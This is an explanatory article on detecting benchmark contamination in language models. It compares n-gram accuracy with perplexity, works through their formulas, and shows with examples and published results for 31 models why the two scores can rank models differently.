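# Why exact-match contamination scores and perplexity can rank the same language models differently

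## Benchmark contamination and the two scores used to look for it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes those questions or answers, exact or altered. A contaminated model may do well because its training included the test, which makes its result a poor measure of the ability the benchmark was designed to test. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outside evaluators look for traces of the benchmark in the model's output. They often compute two scores. N-gram accuracy is the share of attempts in which the model reproduces a short run of the benchmark's text exactly. Perplexity summarises how probable the benchmark's text is under the model. The two scores often agree on the worst cases but rank many other models differently, partly because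 of how evaluators calculate them.

### Tokens, probabilities and greedy decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "She worked for 50", a model might give "minutes" a probability of 0.6 and "hours" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. In greedy decoding, the program picks the most probable token at every step.

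Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each next token in the training text. Passages that occur often in that text therefore tend to become more probable, and in extreme cases greedy decoding reproduces them word for word. Both contamination scores depend on this effect.

### What counts as contamination

Definitions of contamination vary in how much alteration they allow. *Benchmark Contamination*, a taxonomy by Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), classes exposure as direct contamination if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, whether the item reached the training data verbatim, partly paraphrased, translated or in a new layout. It puts training on the source documents used to write the questions in a separate class. The definition in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also includes "derivative discussions" of an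 item. That paper lists the usual routes to contamination: a web crawl picks up the benchmark's own files or a blog post that works through some of its problems, a collection of instruction data contains benchmark-like questions and answers, or sometimes a developer adds the items on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard.

Angulo and colleagues compare the result to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and one by having had the answer key. Their marks alone don't show which one reasoned. Contamination can also put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one, because it raises some models' scores more than others. The gain depends on a model's size and on how much of the benchmark its developer's data contained.

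### Searching the corpus and scoring the model

The direct way to find contamination is to search the training corpus for the benchmark's text. To do this, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*. They cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and looked up every string. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred somewhere in the corpus, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "clean" below that. They sampled 1,000 test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems with worked solutions, and found 5.5% of them dirty in a web crawl from January 2025, compared with 0.2% in a corpus that ends in 2022. Across all the benchmarks they checked, 58% of the dirty entries in the 2025 crawl appeared with their answers in the benchmark's own form. Another 30.2% appeared without the answer,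 which helps a model less.

Exact search misses copies with small changes of wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded equivalents of programming problems in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, then ran standard decontamination filters over the pairs they found. No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs.

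Most evaluators cannot search the training corpus because they do not have it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the documentation of 30 models and found that developers had reported train-test overlap for nine, releasing the training data for four and publishing statistics for five. For the other models, an outsider has to score the model itself. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) distinguishes n-gram overlap, which compares the benchmark with the training corpus and so requires access to both, from perplexity, which requires only the model's output probabilities. N-gram accuracy, despite its similar name to n-gram overlap, is based on what a model generates and can be computed without the corpus.

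### The two formulas

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, used both scores in one procedure and ran it on 31 models. They used GSM8K and MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems, as test material.

For perplexity they place the worked solution after the question and the marker "Answer: ", and they score the solution only. If the solution consists of the tokens x₁ to xₜ, then

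perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all text before xᵢ) )

where the sum runs over the t tokens of the solution. "All text before xᵢ" includes the question and the marker, so the question influences the score without being part of it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A model that divided its probability evenly among four candidates each time would have a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean less surprising text. Xu and colleagues leave the question out because developers do not always train a model to predict the question part of an example.

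For n-gram accuracy they join question and solution with a single space and draw five starting points at random from the joined text. At each point the model receives everything up to there as its prompt and continues by greedy decoding for n tokens, with n set to 5 or 10. The attempt counts 1 if all n tokens match the original exactly and 0 otherwise. For S items with K starting points each (K = 5),

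n-gram accuracy = (number of exact matches) / (S × K)

This calculation needs only generated text. It therefore works on commercial models whose interfaces hide the token probabilities, where perplexity is out of reach.

Perplexity covers only the solution, while n-gram accuracy covers both the question and the solution. In a benchmark with long questions and short answers, most of the n-gram starting points fall in the question, which perplexity does not directly measure. A model that had memorised only the questions could therefore have high n-gram accuracy and ordinary perplexity.

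For example, one GSM8K problem asks how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at 12 dollars an hour. The reference solution calculates a rate of 0.2 dollars a minute, and its next line starts "Working 50 minutes, she earned". Suppose that each word or punctuation mark is one token, and that a model produces the invented probabilities below.

| Token in the solution | Probability | Most probable token at that point? |
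|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.20 | No ("For" has 0.45) |
| 50 | 0.90 | Yes |
| minutes | 0.95 | Yes |
| , | 0.90 | Yes |
| she | 0.80 | Yes |
| earned | 0.70 | Yes |

The average negative logarithm of the six probabilities is 0.409, so the perplexity for this stretch is exp(0.409), or about 1.50. The full calculation would include every token of the solution. A 5-gram that starts at "Working" fails to match because greedy decoding produces "For" instead, even though the later tokens have high probabilities. If the randomly chosen starting point had been one token later, the target would have been "50 minutes, she earned", and the model would have matched all five tokens. With two matches from five starting points, the item scores 40%, and the benchmark score is the average over all items.

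### The paraphrased reference set

A low perplexity on GSM8K may come from contamination, but it may also come from a strong model and predictable solutions. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators need comparison text of the same difficulty that the model has not seen. The benchmark's own test questions may also have leaked, and new exam questions rarely match the old ones in difficulty. Xu and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reword every question and solution while keeping the problem, the reasoning and the format. This paraphrased reference set stands in for similar unseen text. They generated three versions of each benchmark and averaged the scores over them to reduce the influence of any one rewording.

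The paraphrase is an imperfect stand-in because it can keep parts of the original. In one GSM8K problem, Hana sells 4/7 of a stamp collection for 28 dollars; in the paraphrase, Hana receives 28 dollars by selling 4/7 of it. The connecting words in the solution also change, but the arithmetic stays the same. A model that had memorised the original would have an advantage on parts of the paraphrase, so the gap between the two versions would understate what it had memorised. The gap can also overstate memorisation, since sensitivity to wording alone can produce a gap that resembles contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a benchmark's original wording correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but in many other cases do the reverse. Those results concern correct answers rather than token probabilities, but they are still a reason for caution.

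From the two versions Xu and colleagues calculate the gap Δ and the relative drop δ. For n-gram accuracy, where higher is better,

Δ = original score − paraphrase score, and δ = (Δ / original score) × 100%

Lower perplexity is better, so they reverse the subtraction for that measure. A positive drop then always means that the model did better on the original. Dividing by the original score makes models of unequal strength easier to compare, but it does not put the two measures on the same scale. The relative drop in n-gram accuracy cannot exceed 100%, because accuracy on the paraphrase cannot fall below zero. Since perplexity has no upper limit, its relative drop can exceed 100%.

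The last step makes use of the fact that GSM8K and MATH each come in two parts, a training split that developers may use to teach their models and a test split for evaluation only. The train-test difference is the relative drop on the training split minus the relative drop on the test split:

train-test difference = δ(train) − δ(test)

GPT-3.5 reworded both splits with the same instructions, so any bias from its phrasing should affect both about equally, and the subtraction removes most of it. The remainder is the model's extra familiarity with the original wording of the training split. That familiarity is not necessarily a sign of misconduct, since OpenAI disclosed that it had used the GSM8K and MATH training sets for GPT-4. Comparisons become unfair when some developers use training sets without disclosing it.

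### Qwen-7B on GSM8K

Qwen-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest train-test difference on GSM8K by 5-gram accuracy among the 31 models. Xu and colleagues report these figures for it:

| Score | Split | Original | Paraphrase (mean of three) | Gap Δ | Relative drop δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram accuracy | Training | 38.47% | 21.52% | 16.95 points | 44.06% |
| 5-gram accuracy | Test | 22.30% | 20.40% | 1.90 points | 8.52% |
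| Perplexity | Training | 2.14 | 3.04 | 0.90 | 42.06% |
| Perplexity | Test | 2.77 | 3.22 | 0.45 | 16.25% |

On the training split, 5-gram accuracy falls from 38.47% on the original wording to 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of (38.47 − 21.52) / 38.47 = 44.06%. The relative drop on the test split is 8.52%, so the train-test difference is 44.06 − 8.52 = 35.54 percentage points. Only the accuracy on the original wording of the training split stands out, since the other three accuracies lie between 20% and 23%. Training on that original text would produce this pattern, whereas general skill at arithmetic should help about as much with the test split and the paraphrases.

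The perplexity rows support the same conclusion, with a train-test difference of 25.81, but their test-split drop is nearly twice as large as the one in 5-gram accuracy. The two scores therefore differ on the test split even for a model on which they otherwise agree.

### When the train-test difference is near zero

A train-test difference near zero can mean that neither split was in the training data or that both were. If neither was, the originals and the paraphrases are about equally unfamiliar to the model, so both relative drops are small. If both were, the model does better on the originals in each split, so both drops are large and cancel when subtracted. Xu and colleagues give both explanations on the release page for their code. A clearly negative difference suggests that the test split leaked more than the training split did. A large positive difference suggests that the training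 split leaked, but it does not rule out leakage of the test split.

The separate drops help distinguish exposure to both splits from exposure to neither. On MATH, Mistral-7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has relative drops in 5-gram accuracy of 5.68% on the training split and 6.17% on the test split, a difference of −0.49. On GSM8K, its drops are 6.21% and 5.25%, a difference of 0.96. Qwen-14B, a larger version of Qwen-7B, has a difference of only 3.15 on MATH, but its drops are 34.19% and 31.04%. Neither model's difference is remarkable on its own, but Qwen-14B's drops on MATH are five to six times as large as Mistral-7B's, which fits exposure to both splits much better than exposure to neither.

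This is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof. Xu and colleagues point out that training on one split also improves a model's predictions on the other, because the two share a style and a type of problem. Part of a large drop on the test split may therefore come from training on the other split.

### Verbatim recall and adaptation

That spillover from one split to the other is why two effects of training should be distinguished. Verbatim recall means reproducing training text word for word because the model saw it, not because the text is predictable. In the Weng example, the token "minutes" after "Working 50" is weak evidence of recall, since the question mentions 50 minutes of babysitting. Starting the line with "Working" would be slightly better evidence, because "For" would have served as well. A long run of such arbitrary choices, all matching the benchmark, would be hard to explain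 without recall.

Adaptation is a model's general shift towards a benchmark's content, task or style, and it can occur without verbatim recall. GSM8K solutions have a recognisable layout, with short sentences, annotated sums and a last line giving the answer after four hash signs. A model trained on many solutions in that layout would have lower perplexity on a GSM8K solution it had never seen.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies a broad family of such practices, such as using question-answering templates during a model's main training. It treats them as legitimate and distinct from leakage, but finds that they have a large effect on comparisons between models. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 scored on average 19 percentage points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same training compute.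 When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on mathematical problems, the gap shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

One round of training can produce both recall and adaptation, each to some degree. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems. Accuracy rose by 17 points on the copied half and by 9 points on the other half. About half of the improvement therefore extended to new problems of the same kind, and the other eight points were specific to the copied problems. Even those eight points need not reflect word-for-word recall, because accuracy measures correct answers and a model can remember a solution's method without its wording. A model can also recall the text only partially, reproducing one sentence of a solution exactly and rewording the next.

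## How the two scores are related and when their order reverses

A model with such partial recall will match some runs of tokens and miss others, yet it may still give the whole solution a high probability. Both contamination scores come from the same probability distributions, but n-gram accuracy depends on the rank of each correct token and perplexity on its probability. The two scores usually agree, but they can rank two models in opposite orders, even when nobody has reworded or reformatted the text.

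### First choices and probabilities

Suppose the target is a run of five tokens. Greedy decoding gets the first one right if the correct token has the highest probability. The model then predicts the second token from the original text, so the same condition applies. The attempt succeeds only if the correct token ranks first at all five positions. The size of its lead doesn't matter. A correct token with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99, and so does one with 0.2 if every other token has less.

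Perplexity does not depend on how the correct token ranks among the alternatives. A correct token with a probability of 0.45 adds 0.80 to the sum of negative logarithms, whether the strongest alternative has a probability of 0.44 or 0.55. N-gram accuracy counts the token as a match in the first case and a miss in the second.

Xu and colleagues connect the two scores with a product:

p(n-gram | prompt) = p(first token) × p(second token) × … × p(nth token)

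where each probability depends on all the text before that token. They reason that a lower perplexity means higher probabilities for the correct tokens, which makes an exact match more likely. But the product gives the chance of producing the run by sampling, in which a program draws each token at random according to its probability. Their own procedure uses greedy decoding, where chance plays no part. If five correct tokens each have a probability of 0.51, sampling produces all five together only 3.5% of the time, since 0.51⁵ = 0.035, while greedy decoding produces them every time. Lower one of the five to 0.49 and give a rival token the other 0.51, and sampling succeeds 3.3% of the time, almost as often as before. Greedy decoding now never succeeds.

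Studies of how much training text a model can reproduce include examples of the two scores disagreeing in both directions. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a passage in which one correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding departed from the original text there. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens still reproduced the target with a probability of 16.2%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in the other direction. In a run of 50 tokens, the first has a probability of 99%, and each of the other 49 is the most probable token at its position but has a probability of only 1%. Greedy decoding would always produce this run, although its total probability is about 10⁻⁹⁸ and its perplexity is about 91.

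### A worked reversal

Two invented models show how the order can reverse. Both score the same long text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.6 everywhere | 0.99 for 90% of tokens, 0.2 for 10% |
| Correct token is the first choice | Always | Only where it has 0.99 |
| Average negative logarithm | 0.511 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 5-gram accuracy | 100% | About 59% |

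Model B has a much lower perplexity than Model A because its near-certainty on nine out of ten tokens outweighs its poor predictions on the tenth. Model A has a much higher n-gram accuracy because it gets every n-gram right. An evaluator who treated the two scores as interchangeable would suspect Model B of contamination based on perplexity, but Model A based on n-gram accuracy.

The 59% figure is 0.9⁵, the chance that five tokens in a row contain no miss if misses occur independently. Where the misses fall can change it a good deal. In a text of 100 tokens, a run of five can start in 96 places. Ten misses spread evenly, ten tokens apart, each spoil five runs and leave 46 of the 96 intact, or 48%. Ten misses in one block in the middle spoil only 14 runs in total and leave 85% intact. Perplexity is 1.19 in both cases because it is computed from a sum, which does not depend on the order of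 its terms.

Misses in real benchmark text seem to cluster. If they were independent and equally common everywhere, a model's 10-gram accuracy would be about the square of its 5-gram accuracy. Qwen-7B's 5-gram accuracy on the GSM8K training split is 38.47%, which would give 14.8% for ten tokens, but Xu and colleagues measured 25.97%. This may be because some stretches of a solution are much easier than others, or because the model reproduces some solutions well and others badly. Perplexity averaged over the benchmark would not reveal this clustering.

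Overconfidence can also reverse the order. Suppose that Model C's first choice is correct 90% of the time and always has a probability of 0.995, which leaves at most 0.005 for the correct token on a miss. Model D's first choice is correct 80% of the time and always has a probability of 0.8, and on a miss the correct token gets the remaining 0.2. Model C matches about 59% of 5-grams and Model D about 33%, but Model D has the lower perplexity, 1.65 against at least 1.71. Model C gives the correct token so little probability on a miss that its perplexity is higher even though its first choices are more accurate.

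*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes this conflict more generally. It plots curves of equal perplexity against confidence and accuracy and finds clear regions where the model with lower perplexity is less accurate. It assumes the same confidence for every prediction so that the curves can be calculated, and acknowledges that this may not be true of any real dataset. The analysis therefore shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often evaluators should expect them.

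### Longer runs and apparent jumps

Around 2022 researchers reported "emergent abilities", skills that the smaller models in a family seemed to lack and the larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score produced many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all of an L-token answer right with probability roughly p to the power L, the same calculation as 0.9⁵. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p), which changes linearly with p.

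| Share of tokens correct | Expected errors in 5 tokens | All 5 correct | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 60% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on whole answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that the smaller models, whose accuracy had appeared to be zero, were above chance. In a survey of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% appeared under one of two scores, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none.

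Their explanation probably doesn't cover every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found jumps on three BIG-Bench tasks under scores that give partial credit, including ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording. This is weak counter-evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues count a version of ROUGE among the scores that distort gradual change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides stronger counter-evidence. It followed models through training and found that results on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve sharply at a certain level of training loss, even when the score was the probability of the correct option rather than the number of right answers.

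Only the arithmetic matters for n-gram accuracy, and the dispute does not affect it. Schaeffer and colleagues take p from the model's probabilities and admit that tokens are not independent. Under greedy decoding, the relevant p is the share of positions where the correct token is the model's first choice. If that share is 85% on a benchmark's original wording and 80% on a paraphrase, the 5-gram accuracies are about 44% and 33%, a relative drop of 26%. With ten tokens they are about 20% and 11%, a relative drop of 45%, even though the model and its per-token advantage on the original text are unchanged. Measured results follow this pattern. Qwen-7B's relative drop on the GSM8K training split is 44.06% with five tokens and 58.64% with ten. A relative drop in n-gram accuracy therefore means little without the value of n, and a small difference in how often the first choice is correct can look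 like a large difference in recall.

### How far one score limits the other

Although the order can reverse, a sufficiently low perplexity does guarantee some exact matches. When a correct token is not the first choice, some other token is at least as probable. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the correct token has at most 1/2, and it adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the sum of negative logarithms. Every other token adds zero or more. If a share m of all tokens are misses, the average is therefore at least m × ln 2. Since that average is the logarithm of the perplexity,

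m ≤ ln(perplexity) / ln 2

Each miss can spoil at most five runs of five tokens: the one that starts at the miss and the four that start just before it. In a long text, the share of 5-grams that match is therefore at least

1 − 5 × ln(perplexity) / ln 2

| Perplexity | Largest possible share of misses | 5-gram accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2.9% | 86% |
| 1.05 | 7.0% | 65% |
| 1.10 | 13.8% | 31% |
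| 1.15 or more | 20% or more | 0% |

The guarantee holds only below a perplexity of 2^(1/5), or about 1.149. A text could reach that perplexity if the model gave every fifth token a probability of 1/2, ranked another token ahead of it, and gave all the remaining tokens a probability of 1. Every run of five tokens would then contain a miss. For 10-grams, the limit is lower, at 2^(1/10) or about 1.07.

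Few released models come near these values. Across the 31 models that Xu and colleagues tested on both splits of GSM8K and MATH, only one perplexity falls below 1.15. Aquila2-34B, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a perplexity of 1.11 on the solutions in the MATH training split. The bound implies that at least a quarter of the 5-grams in those solutions should match, and the measured accuracy is much higher, at 68.86%. For every other model, the perplexity is compatible in principle with any n-gram accuracy. The bound also requires both scores to cover the same tokens after the same prompt, and the two scores that Xu and colleagues use don't meet this condition.

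In the other direction, high n-gram accuracy puts no useful upper limit on perplexity, because a few tokens can be extremely improbable. Suppose that, of 100 tokens, 95 are the model's first choices, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the other five are adjacent, with a probability of one in a billion each. Nine of the 96 five-token runs contain at least one of these five, so 5-gram accuracy is still 91%, but perplexity is about 2.85 instead of the 1.01 it would be without them. Perplexity can be high even when accuracy is perfect, as in the 50-token example, where it is 91.

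### What a change of format costs

A benchmark whose layout differs from the layout in a model's training data is likely to produce a handful of very improbable tokens. Their effect on perplexity is easiest to calculate in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Each extra nat makes a token about 2.7 times less probable. A 100-token answer with a total negative log-probability of 40 nats averages 0.40 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.49.

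Suppose the model learned this answer with a different delimiter before the final result, and that it therefore gives the benchmark's delimiter a probability about 160,000 times lower. This adds 12 nats, which raises the total to 52 nats and the perplexity to 1.68. At most five of the 96 runs include the delimiter, so 5-gram accuracy falls by no more than about 5 percentage points. Runs that start after the delimiter have it in their prompt, and the model can continue from there as before.

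Now suppose that ten smaller features differ. GSM8K solutions repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, and a developer might remove these annotations before training. If ten of them add 5 nats each, the total rises by 50 nats and perplexity rises by a factor of 1.65, from 1.49 to 2.46. The annotations can also break up to 50 of the 96 runs, about half, if they are at least five tokens apart. In practice, the increase per annotation would probably shrink after the first one or two, because the earlier annotations become part of the prompt and make the later ones more predictable.

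Formatting affects both scores. Xu and colleagues describe n-gram accuracy as the more sensitive one, and it can fall sharply when there are many scattered changes. However, a single delimiter leaves almost every run unchanged while raising perplexity by 13%. Which score moves a model further in a ranking depends on how many places differ, how improbable the original format is at each, and how close the neighbouring models' scores are.

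Comparing against a paraphrase removes part of this effect. The paraphrases keep the layout of GSM8K's final line, so an unfamiliar answer marker affects both versions. If the versions are equally long and the marker adds 12 nats to the total log loss of each, it multiplies both perplexities by the same factor, and the relative drop stays the same.

An unfamiliar format can make a model look either more or less contaminated on n-gram accuracy, depending on which matches it removes. Say a model matches 40% of runs on the original and 20% on the paraphrase, a relative drop of 50%, and the format then removes the matches on a tenth of all runs. If these runs were predictable sums that the model had matched in both versions, the accuracies become 30% and 10%, and the relative drop rises to 67%. If the model had matched them only in the original, the accuracies become 30% and 20%, and the relative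 drop shrinks to 33%.

### Different tokenisers

Models also differ in their tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. This affects perplexity because it is calculated from the average log-probability per token. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to an answer, equivalent to a negative log-probability of 60 nats. If one tokeniser cuts the answer into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the perplexities are exp(60/100) = 1.82 and exp(60/130) = 1.59. The second model appears to predict the text better only because its total is divided by more tokens.

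The relative drop in perplexity still depends on the tokeniser. Suppose both models have a total loss of 90 nats on the paraphrase, which has the same number of tokens as the original. The paraphrase's perplexity is then 35% higher than the original's with the first tokeniser and 26% higher with the second, even though the total loss is 30 nats lower on the original for both models. The train-test difference also depends on the tokeniser.

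A common remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. One byte holds one character of plain English. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (average negative logarithm per token / ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats into bits. If the answer is 400 bytes long, both models score 0.216 bits per byte on it. On a paraphrase of the same length they both score 0.325, which is 50% more. An evaluator who has only a published perplexity can get bits per byte by multiplying its base-2 logarithm by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of bytes. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) does this for text that averages about 4.73 bytes per token, where a perplexity of 10 would correspond to 0.70 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025), which changes the tokenisation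 while a model is running, reports perplexity per byte for the same reason. Perplexity per byte is the ordinary perplexity raised to the power of one over the number of bytes per token, which is 1.16 for both models on the original answer.

Bits per byte avoids dividing by the number of tokens, but it still depends on the tokeniser in other ways. The tokeniser determines which predictions the model was trained to make and the pieces of a word or number it must predict in turn. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) collects several papers that call the measure independent of the tokeniser and lists that belief as its first myth. Contamination scores should still be converted to bits per byte, because otherwise two models that assign the same total probability to a text can get different scores.

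N-gram accuracy has a related problem, since five tokens cover different amounts of text with different tokenisers. In the 400-byte answer, they cover 20 characters on average with the first tokeniser and about 15 with the second, so the second model has less to reproduce in each attempt. Numbers make the difference larger, because some tokenisers split every number into single digits and others keep up to three digits together. When digits are split, all five tokens can fall within a five-digit total, which a model may have calculated. A tokeniser that groups digits uses fewer tokens for the total, so the same run may include several words after it, and matching them depends more on the benchmark's particular wording.

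The n-gram formula does not specify which tokeniser to use. An evaluator who compares models should check in the published code whether each model uses its own tokeniser or all share one. If each model uses its own, the accuracies refer to different lengths of text. A shared tokeniser fixes the length of the target, but it may place a starting point inside text that a model normally handles as one token, which could by itself cause a miss. Comparing a fixed number of characters would also make the lengths equal, but starting points would still need to fall at sensible boundaries.

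### Softer matches

Exact match counts a run with four correct tokens out of five as a miss. Xu and colleagues therefore also count near matches, using two scores that compare the generated run with the original. The first is based on edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into the other. They divide this distance by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity, which must be above 0.9. This allows fewer than one edit for every ten characters. (The formula in their appendix omits the subtraction, so as printed it would give identical strings a similarity of 0.) The second score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words shared by both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the two strings. Its threshold is 0.75.

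In the babysitting problem, greedy decoding changed the original run "Working 50 minutes, she" to "For 50 minutes, she". Changing "Working" to "For" takes five edits in a string of 23 characters, for a similarity of 0.78, so the run fails the edit-distance test. Under ROUGE-L, the result depends on whether the comma counts as a word. If it does, four of the five words agree and the run passes with a score of 0.8. Common ROUGE programs discard punctuation, so three of four words agree and the score is exactly 0.75, just short of passing.

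Xu and colleagues used these tests to look for individual leaked items, which they defined as items where all five sampled runs pass. They used up to 3,000 items from each split.

| Model and split | Exact match | Edit distance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B, GSM8K training | 223 | 266 | 384 |
| Qwen-1.8B, MATH test | 25 | 29 | 51 |
| Aquila2-34B, MATH training | 26 | 42 | 101 |
| Aquila2-34B, GSM8K training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
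| Baichuan2-13B-Base, MATH test | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The looser tests find many more items for the small model Qwen-1.8B and for Aquila2-34B on MATH. On GSM8K, they still find none for Aquila2-34B. The share of its individual runs that pass rises from 37% to 43%, but no item passes in all five runs. This is partly because the model writes a phrase in words where GSM8K has four hash signs, and allowing for small differences does not make the two match.

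A looser matching rule can also count matches that have nothing to do with recall. Baichuan2-13B-Base's 5-gram accuracy shows little sign of exposure to MATH, with relative drops of 1.57% on the training split and 3.97% on the test split. Switching from exact match to ROUGE-L raises its count of suspicious items from zero to six on each split. Six in 3,000 is very few, but the change means that an evaluator cannot compare one model's ROUGE-L count with another's exact-match count.

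A numerical answer can differ from the correct one by a single token and still be far off in value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 differs by one token but is wrong by 7,000. In a contamination test, a near match like this could come from a copy of the problem with altered figures, an arithmetic slip, or incomplete recall of the original, and all three would get the same score. Partial credit also does not necessarily preserve the order of exact-match scores. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found only a weak correlation between token edit distance and exact match on a word-unscrambling task.

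Softer matching also relies on greedy decoding. If the correct token has a probability of 0.49 and a rival has 0.51, greedy decoding picks the rival and may continue with a quite different sentence. ROUGE-L and edit distance then compare that sentence with the original, while perplexity includes the 0.49 and scores the rest of the original text.

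## Rankings of released models under both scores

Reversals of this kind also occur among released models. The main evidence is still the 2024 comparison of 31 models by Xu and colleagues, because later studies that publish both scores cover far fewer models. The models in the comparison are now old, though Xu and colleagues added the Qwen1.5 and Yi1.5 series to their online leaderboard in May 2024. The 2024 tables are therefore a historical record, useful mainly because they give every model's scores on the originals and on each paraphrase.

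### The order on GSM8K and MATH

Xu and colleagues ranked the models by train-test difference, so a model ranks high if its preference for the original wording is much stronger on the training split than on the test split. The table shows eight of the 31 models on GSM8K, where rank 1 is the largest difference.

| Model | Rank by 5-gram accuracy | Difference | Rank by perplexity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
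| Qwen-7B | 1 | 35.54 | 7 | 25.81 |
| InternLM2-7B | 3 | 30.12 | 3 | 64.75 |
| Aquila2-7B | 5 | 23.24 | 1 | 75.25 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 7 | 22.87 | 11 | 10.30 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 9 | 13.65 | 5 | 28.76 |
| Phi-2 | 12 | 10.60 | 31 | −2.03 |
| Orca-2-7B | 14 | 6.45 | 8 | 17.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 0.96 | 19 | −0.63 |

InternLM2 comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ChatGLM2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Phi-2 and Orca-2 from Microsoft. Six models, all from the Qwen, InternLM2 and Aquila2 families, rank in the top seven under both scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that the leading models are essentially the same, with only slight differences in order. That is a fair description of the top of the list, but Phi-2 drops from twelfth place to last.

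Xu and colleagues do not report how closely the two rankings agree overall, but their tables contain enough data to calculate a rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. For the train-test differences, it is about 0.78 on GSM8K and 0.56 on MATH. Phi-2 and its smaller predecessor Phi-1.5 (fifteenth and thirtieth) cause much of the disagreement on GSM8K. Without them, the correlation on GSM8K rises to 0.89.

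The other 29 models fall into two groups. Sixteen are suspicious because they have the largest relative drops on the GSM8K training split, and they are the same sixteen under both scores. Perplexity drops by at least 20.5% for each of them and by at most 4.4% for every other model. Within the suspicious group, the two rankings by train-test difference correlate at 0.76. Among the remaining thirteen models, the correlation is only 0.33, which random rankings of thirteen models would often reach.

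The pattern on MATH is the same but more extreme. The nine models with the largest train-test differences in perplexity are all in the top ten by 5-gram accuracy. Further down, 21 models have perplexity differences between 1.39 and −0.92, so tiny changes move a model many places. Google's Gemma-7B ranks ninth by 5-gram accuracy, with a difference of just 3.54, and twenty-eighth by perplexity, with a difference of just −0.63.

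### How much of the order is noise

N-gram accuracy is measured over a limited number of attempts, so chance affects each result. On GSM8K, Xu and colleagues used five starting points in each of 3,000 training items and all 1,319 test items, giving 15,000 and 6,595 attempts. For a model with 15% accuracy, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 0.29 percentage points on the training split and 0.44 on the test split.

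These errors look small until they go into a relative drop. As shares of 15%, they are 1.9% and 2.9%. The paraphrase accuracies have errors of their own, smaller because each is an average over three versions. Together they give the relative drops standard errors of about 2.2 and 3.4 points, and the train-test difference has one of

√(2.2² + 3.4²) ≈ 4 points

This assumes that all attempts are independent. Attempts on the same item are probably related, which would make the true error larger, but an easy item also tends to have an easy paraphrase, which would make the error smaller. Four points is therefore a rough figure, but sixteen of the 31 models have a train-test difference within four points of zero. Llama-3-8B ranks 27th with a difference of −2.13 and LLaMA-7B ranks 21st with 1.07, and we can't conclude anything about either model from the six places between them.

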